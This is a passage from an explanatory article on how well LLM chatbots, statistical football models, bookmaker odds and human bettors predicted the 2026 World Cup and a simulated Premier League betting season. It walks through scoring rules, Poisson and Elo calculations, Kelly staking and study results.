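| Handicap | 4 | 54.5% | 58.7% | 53.8% (favourite) |
| Half-time and full-time | 3 | 32.7% | 32.9% | 11.1% (random guess) |
| Over or under 2.5 goals | 2 | 56.9% | 52.9% | 53.8% (most common answer) |
| Both teams to score | 2 | 55.0% | 53.8% | 54.8% (most common answer) |
| Exact score | 2 | 13.5% | 13.5% | 13.5% (most common answer) |
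| Odd or even | 1 | 49.4% | 49.0% | 50.0% (random guess) |

On average, the models picked the correct outcome as often as always backing the favourite would have. Only Claude, at 66.3%, did better, and by just two matches. On the handicap, which carried the most points, the models were slightly better than a coin flip. They did far better than random guessing on the half-time and full-time question, but that is a very low standard because one team is usually stronger.

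Claude finished first with 897 points and GLM last with 813. To see how much this order depended on a few results, Wang and colleagues drew 10,000 random sets of 104 matches from the real ones, allowing repeats, and recalculated the match points for each set. Claude came first in 53.6% of them. It was probably the best choice of the six for this scoring system, but the evidence is weak.

Accuracy varied greatly between rounds. The models averaged 86.5% in the round of 32 and 52.1% in the round of 16. In the two semi-finals, only one of their twelve outcome picks was right. Wang and colleagues conclude that accuracy depends on how unequal the teams are, not on how much information is available, since the files on the teams were longest at the end of the tournament. This is plausible, but the semi-finals, the final and the third-place match make up only four matches. With two semi-finals, a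 single upset limits every model that backed the favourite to at most 50% for that round.

### Why a majority vote adds nothing

The six models each picked the bookmaker's favourite in between 85.6% and 90.4% of matches. They each predicted between 8 and 14 draws, although 27 occurred. They also predicted fewer goals than the 303 that the teams scored. The score 2–1 made up 28.0% of all their score predictions.

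Some of these habits, which Wang and colleagues describe as excessive caution, follow from the questions. Scoring by hit rate discourages predicting draws, as the previous section explained. Asking for the most likely score of each match also tends to produce too few goals across the tournament, even if the forecaster identifies that score correctly every time. In the earlier example of two teams averaging 1.25 goals each, the most likely score is 1–1, which has two goals, but the match averages 2.5.

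The prompt required all seven answers to fit the predicted score, so the frequent 2–1 predictions affected other answers too. A chatbot that predicted 2–1 also had to predict more than 2.5 goals, both teams scoring and an odd total. If the predicted score was wrong, the chatbot could lose points on several questions at once.

The models agreed on the outcome in 76.0% of matches but were right in only 63.9%. The four models in Ding and colleagues' study agreed in 92% of matches. In the eight matches where they disagreed, one model differed from the other three, and the odds were nearly even. In another eight matches, all four wrongly picked the favourite.

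A majority vote improves accuracy when forecasters make different mistakes. If five forecasters are each right 64% of the time and their errors are independent, at least three of them will be right in about 75% of matches. But if all five always make the same pick, the vote is right only 64% of the time. The six models were much closer to the second case. Their majority vote got 65.4% of outcomes right, one match fewer than Claude alone. It did as well as Claude on the handicap and worse than the average model on the number of goals.

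Averaging the probabilities of the seven LLM-SoccerArena models helped little more. The averaged forecast had a Brier score 0.0047 better than a typical model's, and three of the seven models scored better than the averaged forecast. The average correlation between two models' probabilities was 0.943.

Ding and colleagues attribute shared errors to shared sources, since models that search the web read the same previews and odds. But in LLM-SoccerArena, the models' predictions were just as similar without web search as with it, which suggests that web search isn't the main reason. The models had probably learned much the same things about the teams from overlapping training text.

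Agreement among forecasters is not necessarily a fault. If several forecasters knew the true chances in every match, they would all choose the most likely outcome each time, and all be wrong whenever there was an upset. A vote among them cannot remove the uncertainty of the match itself. To do better than picking the favourite, at least some of them would need useful information that the others lack.

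### What a deadline before kick-off rules out

A model tested on past events might remember the result or look it up. Researchers try to prevent this by using only events after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data supposedly ends, or by limiting web searches to pages published before the event. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* why neither precaution is reliable.

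Developers publish cutoff dates as a guide for users, but models may have information about some later events. Web pages can change while their listed date stays the same, and search engines rank old pages using what became important later. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to pages from before December 2018, the city's virology institute still appeared prominently, although it became famous only after the Covid-19 pandemic began.

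It is less clear how much memory improves a model's score. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models without web access on 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. It compared their accuracy on questions settled by the end of 2024 and on those settled from 30 June 2025 onwards. Accuracy did not drop sharply on the later questions, which suggests that the models were not relying mainly on memory.

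This comparison has a flaw, because the cutoff of one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was January 2026. Its training data may have covered many of the "later" questions. Claude Opus 4.1, with an estimated cutoff of March 2025, gives a cleaner test. It scored 0.211 on the earlier questions and 0.183 on the later ones, so it did slightly better where it could not have remembered the answer. (These are Brier scores for yes-or-no questions, which run from 0 to 1 and are not comparable with the football scores above.)

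Li and colleagues did find a sign of memory in questions that attracted a lot of betting, which were harder than obscure ones only in the later period. World Cup matches are among the most widely reported events in the world, so a test on past matches would be especially vulnerable to the effects of memory.

Predictions saved before kick-off avoid the problem, because the result cannot yet be in the model's training data or on the web. The University of Cologne's *Artificial intelligence football championship* explains that LLM-SoccerArena timestamps each prediction and records whether the model searched the web. Wang and colleagues limited the team files to results of matches already played, requested predictions only before kick-off, and fixed the prompt and scoring before calling the models. They also kept every run, which matters because an organiser can still mislead readers by asking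 a chatbot five times before kick-off and publishing only the best or worst answer.

Even with a deadline, a model can copy other people's forecasts. Betting odds are public before the match, and a model that repeats them will look like a competent forecaster. Paleka and colleagues warn that claiming LLMs "match human performance" can then be circular. The near-perfect correlations with the odds in Ding and colleagues' study are consistent with such copying but do not prove it, because any two good forecasters will give similar probabilities for the same match.

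*AIA Forecaster* (2025), the technical report on a forecasting system built from LLMs, cites an earlier benchmark in which the best LLM forecaster received the prediction market's price in its prompt and scored 0.109 (lower is better). The price alone scored 0.096, so the model would have done better by repeating it. The newer system also used the price but improved on it, scoring 0.075. A model with access to a price can therefore still add useful judgement of its own, but its score is hard to interpret without the price's score for comparison.

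In the closed-book condition of LLM-SoccerArena, the models could not look up current odds, which limits copying. Their training text may still have included earlier odds and expert previews. A betting site shows its customers the odds as they choose, so users of 1xBet Kazakhstan could have followed the favourite as easily as a chatbot with web access.

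## Statistical models built for football

News reports about "AI predictions" for the World Cup often refer to statistical models rather than chatbots. Universities, banks and sports data companies build these models only to forecast football, and the press tends to call them supercomputers. The unnamed AI models in 1xBet Kazakhstan's comparison could have included one of them.

A statistical model calculates its probabilities in fixed steps, unlike a chatbot. It rates the teams, turns the ratings into an average number of goals for each side, turns those averages into a probability for every score, and simulates the tournament thousands of times.

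### From ratings to expected goals

Many models start from Elo ratings, a system first developed for chess. Each team has one number, which rises after good results and falls after bad ones. Rezaei and Samadi (2026), in *Predicting the 2026 FIFA World Cup with Sufficient Dimension Reduction*, set out a common version. It first calculates the result that the ratings imply, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0:

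Expected result = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

D is the team's rating minus its opponent's, plus 100 if the team plays at home. After the match, the rating changes by K × G × (actual result − expected result). K is 60 for a World Cup match and 20 for a friendly. G is 1 for a draw or a one-goal win, 1.5 for a two-goal win, and higher for bigger wins.

In their example, Spain has 2,123 points and Morocco 1,923, so Spain's expected result on neutral ground is 0.76. If Spain won a World Cup match by one goal, it would gain about 14 points. It would lose about 16 points for a draw and about 46 for a one-goal defeat. Morocco's rating would move by the same amount in the opposite direction.

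The next step is to calculate each team's expected goals, the average number it would score if the same match were played many times. In Rezaei and Samadi's model, a lead of 200 points multiplies the stronger team's average by 1.34 and divides the weaker team's by the same factor. After adjustments for recent scoring, Spain has 1.68 expected goals and Morocco 0.89.

Other models use more information. *Football meets machine learning* (Zeileis, 2026) describes a model by an international team of researchers that combines four measures of strength, based on eight years of results, the odds of 24 bookmakers, ratings of individual players and the players' estimated market values. It also uses facts such as FIFA rank and national income. The researchers trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on the men's World Cups and European Championships from 2006 to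 2024 to calculate expected goals from these inputs.

### From expected goals to scores

Most of these models use the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count when events happen independently at a steady average rate. If a team averages λ goals, its chance of scoring exactly k is:

P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

Suppose team A has 1.6 expected goals and team B has 0.9. Team A then has a 32.3% chance of scoring exactly once, and team B has a 40.7% chance of not scoring. If the teams' goal counts are independent, the chance of a 1–0 win for A is 0.323 × 0.407, or 13.1%. The probability of every other score is calculated the same way.

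| | B scores 0 | B scores 1 | B scores 2 | B scores 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scores 0 | 8.2% | 7.4% | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| A scores 1 | 13.1% | 11.8% | 5.3% | 1.6% |
| A scores 2 | 10.5% | 9.5% | 4.3% | 1.3% |
| A scores 3 | 5.6% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 0.7% |

The probabilities of all the scores in which A has more goals, including the rare ones outside the table, add up to a 54% chance that A wins. The chance of a draw is 25%, and the chance that B wins is 21%.

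In *Machine learning gives the U.S. a 1% chance of winning* (2026), Zeileis compares this to rolling two loaded dice, one for each team. For the opening match, Mexico's die averaged 1.9 goals and South Africa's 0.7, which gave Mexico a 65% chance of winning. Mexico won 2–0, a score that had about a 13% chance at those averages.

### How accurate a forecaster can be

Even someone who knew the true averages in the match between A and B would be right at most 54% of the time, by picking A. An exact-score prediction would be right 13% of the time. More information would help only if it changed the averages.

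One-sided matches are easier to predict. With 2.5 expected goals against 0.4, the stronger team wins 83% of the time, and the most likely score, 2–0, has a 17% chance. In a tournament split evenly between these two kinds of match, the best possible average hit rate would be a little under 70%, and the best possible exact-score rate would be about 15%.

Exact-score rates are close to this limit. The entrants in AIWC26 got between 6 and 10 of 72 scores right, according to *How the five AIs actually did*. A rate of 13% would give about 9. Some studies use an easier test. For example, *Information Specialization and Constrained Synthesis in Multi-Agent LLM Forecasting* (2026) also checks whether the actual score is among a model's three most likely scores. In the match between A and B, the top three scores have a combined chance of 35%.

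Hit rates at past tournaments were lower than in 2026. Rezaei and Samadi tested seven conventional models on the 2018 and 2022 World Cups, and each got 51% to 55% of outcomes right. The prediction site TeamRankings reports 54% to 55% for five rating models over seven international tournaments.

Rezaei and Samadi's new method, which also uses the ratings of previous months, reached 67% to 70% on the same two World Cups. Its ranked probability scores were about 0.13, compared with 0.21 to 0.22 for the conventional models. An improvement that large from a few months of old ratings is hard to believe. One possible explanation is that a team's rating for the month of a match already included the result, although Rezaei and Samadi state that they used only earlier data. They also give Spain a 63% chance of beating Morocco, but independent Poisson distributions with their stated goal averages give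 56%.

### Where independence fails

The multiplication in the table assumes that one team's goals have no effect on the other's. In real matches, a team that falls behind attacks more, and two teams that are level late in the game may both settle for a draw.

Forecasters still use a correction that Mark Dixon and Stuart Coles proposed in 1997 for the probabilities of the four lowest scores. It usually makes 0–0 and 1–1 more likely and 1–0 and 0–1 less likely. In the match between A and B, a moderate correction adds 1.2 percentage points to each of the two draws and takes the same amount from each of the two narrow wins. The probability of a draw rises from 25% to 27%, and the most likely score changes from 1–0 to 1–1. A win for Team A is still the most likely outcome, so the correction matters much more for exact scores than for hit rate.

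Tournament rules can have a larger effect. Before Algeria played Austria in the last round of group matches, one simulation gave Algeria a 99.9% chance of advancing if it drew. *How Models Get Better After They're Wrong*, an issue of a daily newsletter on World Cup forecasts, reports that the betting market made a draw the most likely outcome, which is rare. The newsletter's own model, which used only past results and Elo ratings, gave the highest probability, 38%, to an Algerian win, but the match ended 3–3.

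### Simulating the tournament

To forecast the champion, a computer draws a random score for every group match from that match's probabilities. It then works out the group tables, fills in the knockout bracket and simulates the knockout matches through to the final. Zeileis's team also simulated extra time and decided penalty shoot-outs by coin toss. A team's chance of winning the title is the share of simulated tournaments it wins.

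More runs reduce the random error in the share of simulations a team wins, but they do not correct errors in the team ratings. With 25,000 runs, a figure of 16% has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. With 1,000 runs, a figure of 26% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. A University of Portsmouth model ran a million simulations and made England the favourite, at 15.9%.

The investment bank Goldman Sachs and the American forecaster Nate Silver also published forecasts within days of each other. RealClearMarkets' *Handicapping Gold Versus Silver In the World Cup* (2026) traces almost every gap between their models and the betting market to specific modelling decisions. Silver and George's model, described in *2026 World Cup Predictions* (2026), corrects for absent players, gives each host its own home advantage and adjusts a team's rating when the team plays better or worse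 than expected. It also allows for a team being in unexpectedly good form throughout the tournament, whereas a model with fixed ratings treats each match as independent of earlier ones.

### The 2026 forecasts and what happened

The best-known forecast came from the sports data company Opta. According to SPORTbible (2026), its model uses betting odds and the company's own team rankings. SPORTbible's figures for England, France and Argentina come from an early run of 10,000 simulations. Spain had a 16.1% chance of winning the tournament in both that run and the later run of 25,000 that Euronews (2026) reported.

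The University of Liverpool's *Is it Euro 2024 all over again?* (2026) describes the third forecast in the table. Its model rates individual players and how they interact, and simulates injuries, suspensions, weather and altitude.

| Chance of winning the title | Spain | England | France | Argentina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opta | 16.1% | 11.2% | 13.0% | 10.4% |
| Zeileis's team | 14.5% | 12.4% | 12.4% | 8.2% |
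| University of Liverpool | 26.1% | 17.0% | 13.5% | 12.4% |
| Actual finish | Champion | Third | Fourth | Runner-up |

All three models ranked Spain first, and Spain won. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Spain outlasts Argentina to complete a star-studded World Cup final* (2026) reported that the only goal came in extra time, in the 106th minute. The Liverpool researchers had predicted a final between England and Spain, but England lost its semi-final to Argentina. Even the most likely final is improbable before the tournament. In another set of 100,000 simulations, reported in Fox News' *2026 World Cup Simulated 100,000 Times* (2026), the most common final, France against Spain, occurred in only 7% of runs.

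Zeileis's model ranked Germany fourth, with an 11.2% chance, while many bookmakers ranked it seventh. The model also rated Argentina and Brazil lower than the bookmakers did. Germany lost in the first knockout round and Argentina reached the final, which favours the bookmakers, but Brazil's defeat in the round of 16 favours the model.

Opta initially had Spain as favourite but moved France ahead after the group stage, with an 18.7% chance of winning the tournament, according to razomua.media's *Algorithm vs. Intuition* (2026). Before the semi-finals, Opta gave France 34.5%, Spain 23.45%, England 21.94% and Argentina 20.55%, the Kazakh news site Caravan (2026) reported. France then lost to Spain. The prediction market Kalshi also favoured the losing side in both semi-finals, according to Fortune (2026).

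### Why the champion is a weak test

A favourite with a 16% chance of winning the World Cup will fail to win about five times in six. Because the tournament is held every four years, even a perfect model's favourite would win only about once in 25 years if it always had that chance. Whether the favourite wins a single World Cup is therefore little evidence of how good the model is.

Spain's victory is reasonable evidence for Opta's forecast over pure guessing, but it does little to separate Opta from two other models. Treating all 48 teams as equal would have given Spain a 2.1% chance, and Opta's figure was nearly eight times as high. However, Opta's figure was only 1.1 times that of Zeileis's team and about 1.2 times the 13% from a German model that had Argentina narrowly first, described in *Media Coverage of the FIFA World Cup 2026 Prediction Project*. Judging the forecasts only by their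 favourites would count Opta as right and the German model as wrong, even though they gave Spain similar chances.

The video game EA Sports FC also predicted that Spain would win, according to Fox Sports' *EA Sports FC Correctly Predicts, Another, World Cup Winner In Spain*. Zeileis's team correctly picked the United States to win the 2019 Women's World Cup, but its favourites did not win the men's tournament in 2022 or the women's in 2023.

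### Results match by match

Probabilities for individual matches are a better test because there are 104 of them. After 65 group matches, the betting market had the best average Brier score in the newsletter's table, 0.511, followed by Opta with 0.515 and Silver's model with 0.519. The newsletter's own results-based model, which ignored squads and team news, had 0.558. The gap between Opta and the market is too small to mean much, but both were clearly ahead of the newsletter's model.

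These comparisons can change quickly. In *How Do You Grade a Forecast?*, the same newsletter found after 31 matches that its model was overconfident, because teams the model gave about a 76% chance of winning had won only half the time. After 65 matches, the newsletter concluded that the model was too cautious about favourites.

*Why Football Forecasts Need a Public Record* (Dabrowski, 2026) audited the football site Uanalyse's model after the final, using forecasts saved before each match. The model's most likely outcome was correct in 62 of 104 matches (59.6%), and its Brier score was 0.533. Five knockout matches were level after 90 minutes and won in extra time. Counting those wins as correct would raise the total to 67.

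The model's top picks had an average probability of 54%, which implies about 56 correct picks. Picks with an average probability of 51% were right 52% of the time, and those averaging 70% were right 71% of the time. The exception was a group averaging 60%, in which 20 of 24 picks were right. The model's title forecast did less well. It ranked Spain first on 30 May with a probability of 13.65%, but that figure fell to 9.78% by 5 June and 9.63% after the group stage.

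Dabrowski regrets not saving a simple ratings-only forecast before the tournament, because without one it is hard to tell what the rest of the model added. AIWC26 offers a rough substitute for the group stage, where its ranking formula got 45 of 72 outcomes right and the Uanalyse model got 43.

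## Bookmakers' odds as the yardstick

Betting odds are a demanding baseline for any football prediction contest because few forecasters do much better. They are public before every match and imply a probability for each outcome, so anyone can follow them by always picking the favourite, without knowing anything about football. Users or chatbots that predict no better than this rule have added no information to the odds.

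### How bookmakers set and move their odds

A bookmaker forecasts the match, then lowers the odds to create its margin. *Artificial data in sports forecasting* describes a betting simulation program in which bookmakers can make errors in their forecasts, because real bookmakers do not know the true chances.

Suppose the forecast gives the first team a 53.2% chance of winning, the draw 26.6% and the second team 20.2%. Inverting these probabilities gives odds of about 1.88, 3.76 and 4.95. At those odds, customers would on average get back what they staked. To make a profit, the bookmaker divides each number by about 1.044 and offers 1.80, 3.60 and 4.75.

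The inverses of the offered odds add up to about 1.044. Removing the bookmaker's margin, the excess over 1, recovers the original probabilities of about 53%, 27% and 20%. If these are the true chances, a bet on any of the three outcomes returns about 0.958 on average for every 1 staked. A bettor who knows no more than the bookmaker therefore loses about 4% of stakes on average.

Bookmakers change their odds when there is news, such as an injury, and when too much money goes on one outcome. If customers stake 100 million tenge on this match in proportion to the implied probabilities, the bookmaker pays out about 96 million whatever happens. But if 80 million is on the first team and that team wins, the bookmaker pays out 144 million and loses 44 million. To avoid this, it can lower the odds on the first team and raise the others to attract bets on them.

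The economist Steven Levitt argued in 2004 that bookmakers do not always try to balance the money this way. If they know the public favors a team too much, they can offer worse odds on it and profit from the bias. The implied probabilities would then overstate that team's chances.

*The Profit-Bias Identity in Sports Betting* (Dmochowski, 2026) shows when this strategy is profitable. On a bet with two outcomes, both at odds of 1.91, the bookmaker's ordinary profit is 4.5% of stakes. If one side's true chance is 48% and it attracts 70% of the money, the expected profit rises to about 6.1%. The extra profit depends on the pricing error multiplied by the public's lean to one side, so it requires both. In 1,139 Major League Baseball games, Dmochowski found that the public leaned heavily towards favourites, but detected no matching distortion in the odds. The bookmaker's profit was about what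 its ordinary margin would produce.

That gives some support for reading odds as probabilities, although baseball bettors may behave differently from football fans who back their own country. Research on football has found mixed results. *Integrity at Stake* (2026), a study on detecting suspicious betting, describes a tendency among some bettors to overvalue longshots and undervalue favourites, as well as a sentiment bias towards popular teams.

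The longshot bias affects how to remove the margin. Dividing all three inverse odds by their total assumes that the bookmaker spread its margin proportionally. If it took more of the margin from the longshot, the second team's true chance is below 20% and the favourite's is above 53%. The choice of method matters less for hit rate than for a score based on probabilities, because the favourite usually stays the same.

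### Why the odds are a good forecast

Someone who learns that a key player is injured, or who has built a better statistical model, can make money by betting until the odds change. The odds therefore reflect information from many people who never share it directly. Bookmakers can also compare their odds with their competitors'.

*Beating the bookies with their own numbers* (2017) tested the value of this pooling. The researchers treated the average odds across bookmakers as an accurate estimate, without making football forecasts of their own, and bet when a single bookmaker offered a much better price. The strategy made a profit on years of past matches and then over several months of simulated and real betting, until bookmakers limited the researchers' bets. Any one bookmaker's odds, including 1xBet's, may therefore be a slightly weaker forecast than the average of many.

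Wunderlich and Memmert (2018), in *The Betting Odds Rating System*, built a version of the Elo rating that used the odds from before each match instead of the result. In a test on almost 15,000 European club matches, it forecast later matches better than the ordinary version. Goals involve so much luck that the odds before a match can be a better measure of a team's strength than the result.

*Fair Odds for Noisy Probabilities* (2018) argues that fair odds must differ systematically from bettors' average belief. The difference shrinks as the number of bettors grows, so it should be small for a World Cup match. According to the data company Dune, trading in single-match contracts on the prediction market Kalshi rose from $3 million in May 2026 to $6.5 billion in June.

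Prices also changed a lot during the tournament. Dune reports that the prediction-market price for Spain to win the title fell to 10.2% midway through the group stage and reached 74.3% before the final. A fair comparison has to use the odds from the time of the prediction, since later odds contain information the forecaster did not have.

Odds are only partly a human forecast, because bookmakers and professional bettors use statistical models. Kambi, which supplies betting companies, said its AI platform had proved itself during the World Cup, according to Covers' *Kambi Reports Q2 Growth After AI Powers World Cup Betting* (2026). A user who follows the odds and beats a chatbot may be relying partly on another computer's forecast.

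### What a bettor sees before choosing

A user who opens a betting page for the match described above sees odds of 1.80 for the first team, 3.60 for the draw and 4.75 for the second team. These odds give the user a strong forecast before they start thinking about the match, while a chatbot without web access has only the general knowledge from its training. If 1xBet Kazakhstan's users beat such chatbots, it may be because they had better information rather than better judgement.

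Some contests withhold odds from the models. WorldCupBench, run by the software company Kilo, gave six models the recent form and key players of both teams but no odds, and graded the market separately. Withholding odds is reasonable when comparing models with one another, but it would put them at a disadvantage against bettors.

Chatbots that can search the web can find odds. Dina (2026) reported on 15 July, in *OpenAI is showing Kalshi's World Cup odds inside ChatGPT*, that OpenAI had also begun showing Kalshi's match odds inside ChatGPT. OpenAI added the feature when only the last few matches remained, so it could have made little difference to a comparison that covered the whole tournament.

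The users may still have added knowledge of their own. Some may follow a team closely enough to notice something the bookmaker has missed. To find out, 1xBet Kazakhstan could compare its users' picks with the favourite at the time of each bet.

Suppose a group of users picked the bookmakers' favourite in 90 of the 104 matches and another outcome in the remaining 14. Always picking the favourite would give the same score in those 90 matches, so any difference comes from the other 14. If the users were right in six of the 14 and the favourite won four, the users finished two correct predictions ahead of the odds.

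The users' financial returns would provide another check. At the odds in the example, customers with no special knowledge lose about 4% of their stakes. A group that lost only 1% over a large number of bets would have shown some skill. No known document from 1xBet Kazakhstan gives either figure.

### Four chatbots and the betting market

WC2026-Agents, a World Cup study by Ding and colleagues, made this comparison for chatbots. It included the betting market as a fifth competitor alongside four chatbots, which could look up odds on the web and could decline to bet their virtual $100 on a match.

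The market odds came mostly from a single bookmaker, and for the knockout rounds they were opening odds, which are published before most of the betting. The chatbots made their forecasts about 24 hours before kick-off, so they may have had more recent information. Odds from just before each match would probably have been a stronger benchmark.

| Forecaster | Hit rate | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Calibration error |
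|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 66.4% | 0.4705 | 0.806 | 0.116 |
| ChatGPT | 68.3% | 0.4729 | 0.814 | 0.111 |
| Gemini | 65.4% | 0.4828 | 0.820 | 0.068 |
| Grok | 68.3% | 0.4706 | 0.803 | 0.097 |
| Betting market | 68.3% | 0.4688 | 0.807 | not given |

Lower values are better in the last three columns. To calculate the calibration error, the researchers grouped each chatbot's top picks by their stated probability. They then compared the average probability in each group with the share of correct picks, and averaged the gaps. An error of 0.068 means that the stated probability and the share of correct picks differed by 6.8 percentage points on average.

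Ding and colleagues conclude that no chatbot beat the market, but this depends on which score is used. The market had the best Brier score, while Grok and Claude had slightly better logarithmic scores. In the knockout rounds, Claude, ChatGPT and Grok also had better Brier scores (0.425 to 0.429) than the market (0.431). These differences are too small to show that any forecaster was better. The chatbots' forecasts were about as good as the odds, but the chatbots could have copied the odds.

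All four chatbots were underconfident, because their picks won more often than they predicted. The market's probabilities were also too low. Favourites with an implied probability of around 48% won 62% of the time, and those at around 62% won 78% of the time. An unusually good tournament for favourites would produce this pattern even if the probabilities were reasonable beforehand.

Gemini had the best calibration but the worst Brier score. The study measured calibration error only for the probability of the top pick, averaged over many matches, so this measure could miss mistakes in individual matches. Gemini's Brier score was slightly better than the market's in the group stage (0.485 against 0.486) but much worse in the knockout rounds (0.477 against 0.431).

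### Similar forecasts, different profits

The chatbots' betting results differed much more than their forecasts did. The table includes a strategy of betting $100 on the favourite in every match.

| Bettor | Bets | Total staked | Profit | Return on stakes | Bets won | Bets against the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 104 | $6,305 | +$650 | +10.3% | 67.3% | 5% |
| ChatGPT | 55 | $1,471 | +$118 | +8.0% | 50.9% | 36% |
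| Gemini | 103 | $8,660 | +$322 | +3.7% | 63.1% | 14% |
| Claude | 73 | $1,519 | −$275 | −18.1% | 32.9% | 58% |
| Always the favourite | 104 | $10,400 | +$1,041 | +10.0% | 68.3% | 0% |

Claude had the best Brier score of the four chatbots but was the only one to lose money. It mentioned the betting market in every forecast but bet against the favourite 58% of the time, and those bets lost 24% of the money staked on them. Claude also tended to stake more when it was less confident. Grok did the opposite and bet almost entirely on favourites.

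Ding and colleagues write that betting against the market was unprofitable for all four chatbots, but by their own figures Grok made a 33% profit on its five bets against the favourite. Five bets are too few to prove much. Claude's loss is not strong evidence either. Its average stake was about $21, so three more wins at odds of 5.00 would have produced a small profit.

There may also be a mistake in the knockout results. Ding and colleagues say they graded every match on the score after 90 minutes, so a favourite that won in extra time should count as a wrong pick. They report that the market's favourite was right in 23 of 32 knockout matches and advanced in 24. If both figures are correct, only one favourite advanced after a draw.

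However, Dabrowski's audit of the Uanalyse model found five knockout matches decided in extra time, and the model had favoured the winner in all five. If the market favoured the same teams, at most 19 of its favourites can have won within 90 minutes. Ding and colleagues therefore probably counted wins in extra time as ordinary wins. This would also help explain why the favourite won 68.3% of matches in their study but only 64.4% in WorldCup Arena, whose six models averaged 63.9% accuracy.

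The error would have a large effect on profits. A winning $100 bet on the favourite paid back about $161 on average, so five fewer wins would reduce the simple strategy's profit from $1,041 to about $235. The chatbots' profits would fall too, since they mostly picked the same teams.

### Why a high hit rate can lose money

To make money, a bettor must win more often than the odds require, so even a high win rate can lose money. At odds of 1.60, a bettor who wins 60% of the time loses 4% of stakes, while someone who bets on outsiders at 4.75 and wins only 25% of the time makes a profit of about 19%.

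Profit also depends on how much the bettor stakes. The usual guide is the Kelly criterion, which the physicist John Kelly published in 1956. It gives the share of a bankroll, the money set aside for betting, that makes the bankroll grow fastest in the long run:

Share to stake = (r × p − (1 − p)) / r

Here p is the chance of winning and r is the odds minus 1. At odds of 1.80, a bettor who believes the chance is 60% should stake (0.8 × 0.6 − 0.4) / 0.8, or 10% of the bankroll. If the bettor believes it is 55%, the stake comes out negative, so the bettor should not bet.

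The formula's recommended stake is only as reliable as the probability used to calculate it. If the true chance is 53%, the bettor above risks a tenth of the bankroll on each bet and loses an average of 4.6% of the stake. Professional gamblers often bet only a fraction of the Kelly amount to protect against such errors.

Profit on its own is therefore a poor measure of forecasting skill. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) argue in *Foresight Arena* that profit mixes accuracy with the timing and size of bets and the bettor's appetite for risk. Bet size seems to have mattered in another World Cup contest, in which Stair AI, a company that sells tools for auditing AI agents, had 56 agents bet on the prediction market Polymarket throughout the tournament. The company says 68% of them would have finished with more money if they had based the size of their bets on their own probabilities.

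### A season of Premier League betting

In April 2026, Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* reported a much longer test of betting skill. The start-up General Reasoning gave AI models a virtual bankroll and had them bet through the 2023–24 English Premier League season. The company's researchers describe the test in their paper *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026).

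The models received decades of results, player statistics and past odds, and had to write programs to forecast matches and choose bets. On each matchday, a model saw the odds from shortly before kick-off, placed its bets and then received the results. It could bet on the outcome or on whether the match would have more than 2.5 goals. The odds included a margin of about 5.3%, which the bets had to overcome to make a profit. Each model played the season five times.

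| Model | Average return | Best season | Worst season |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |

These returns are shares of the starting bankroll, so they can't be compared with the returns on stakes in the World Cup study. Every model lost money on average, and only three of the 25 seasons ended in profit. On the bets they placed, all five models gave less accurate probabilities than the odds implied.

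Bettors whose forecasts are weaker than the market's tend to bet where they are wrong, because a match looks like good value when their probability is too high. Luton Town, for example, had not played in the top division since 1992, so the models had no Premier League results for the club in their data. One run of GLM-5 identified its apparent advantage in Luton's matches as false and stopped betting on them, but kept betting on the two other newly promoted teams.

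Many other losses had little to do with football knowledge. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct program for Kelly betting but never used it, and once accidentally staked 98% of its remaining money on one match. Several models declared the season over while matches remained. Ars Technica's headline singled out Grok, one of eight systems in the original test. Two of Grok's three attempts stopped early in this way and the third went bankrupt, so the later version of the paper left Grok out of the main results.

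The test used a past season, so the models' training data might have included some results. GPT-5.4's output included a claim to know the score of Burnley against Manchester City, but the model followed its statistical program instead. Having seen the results would normally improve the bets, so it does not explain the losses. However, the models date from early 2026, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

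Grady and colleagues also gave two people a week each to build betting models. An AI researcher with no betting experience lost 4.3%, and a specialist with two years' experience of football models made 5.1%. Both did better than any AI model's average. A standard statistical method from 1997 lost 15.4%, less than three of the five AI models but more than GPT-5.4 and Claude.

The specialist tried about 260 statistical measures, kept fewer than ten and placed only 39 bets all season. The specialist's profit suggests that skilled people can find value that the AI models missed, but one season is limited evidence. By the specialist's own probabilities, those 39 bets had a 38% chance of losing money.

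## How selection and chance can decide the winner

Luck could decide a contest between 1xBet's users and AI models. An unskilled bettor can finish a World Cup ahead of every chatbot, and even over a whole season a skilled bettor can lose money. The choice of users could also decide the contest, because a company with thousands of customers can look at the results and then pick a group that did well.

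### Four meanings of "users beat AI"

The phrase could mean that the average user was right more often than the models, or that the users' most popular pick was right more often. It could also mean that the best few users finished ahead of every model, or that users made more money. No known document from 1xBet Kazakhstan shows which of these it meant.

The winner can depend on which human score is compared with the chatbot's. Suppose the chatbot gets 66 of the 104 matches right. A thousand users get 61 right on average, the most popular pick for each match is right 68 times, and the best user gets 76. The chatbot beats the average user but loses to the most popular picks and the best user, so the company could truthfully announce a win for its users and the chatbot's developer a win for the chatbot.

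A higher average would be the best evidence that the users predict better as a group, since an average includes the people who did badly. That result would apply only to the group the company chose, and keen bettors probably know more about football than most people do. A fair test would also compare the average user with an average model, not the weakest one.

A group's most popular pick may be right more often than nearly all of its members if their mistakes differ enough. In WorldCupArena, which covers 13 systems, Zhaokai Wang and colleagues report a hit rate of 69.7% for "human fans". That is the score of the most common pick in a group of football fans, with the credit divided when picks tied. The average fan in the group may have done much worse. Among bettors, the most popular pick will usually be the bookmaker's favourite, so a high score may mostly reflect the odds.

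The best users' scores are weak evidence of skill, because any large group will include some very lucky people. Checking whether the same people stay ahead is more informative. The AIWC26 fan, for example, was ahead in the round of 16 but not in the quarter-finals.

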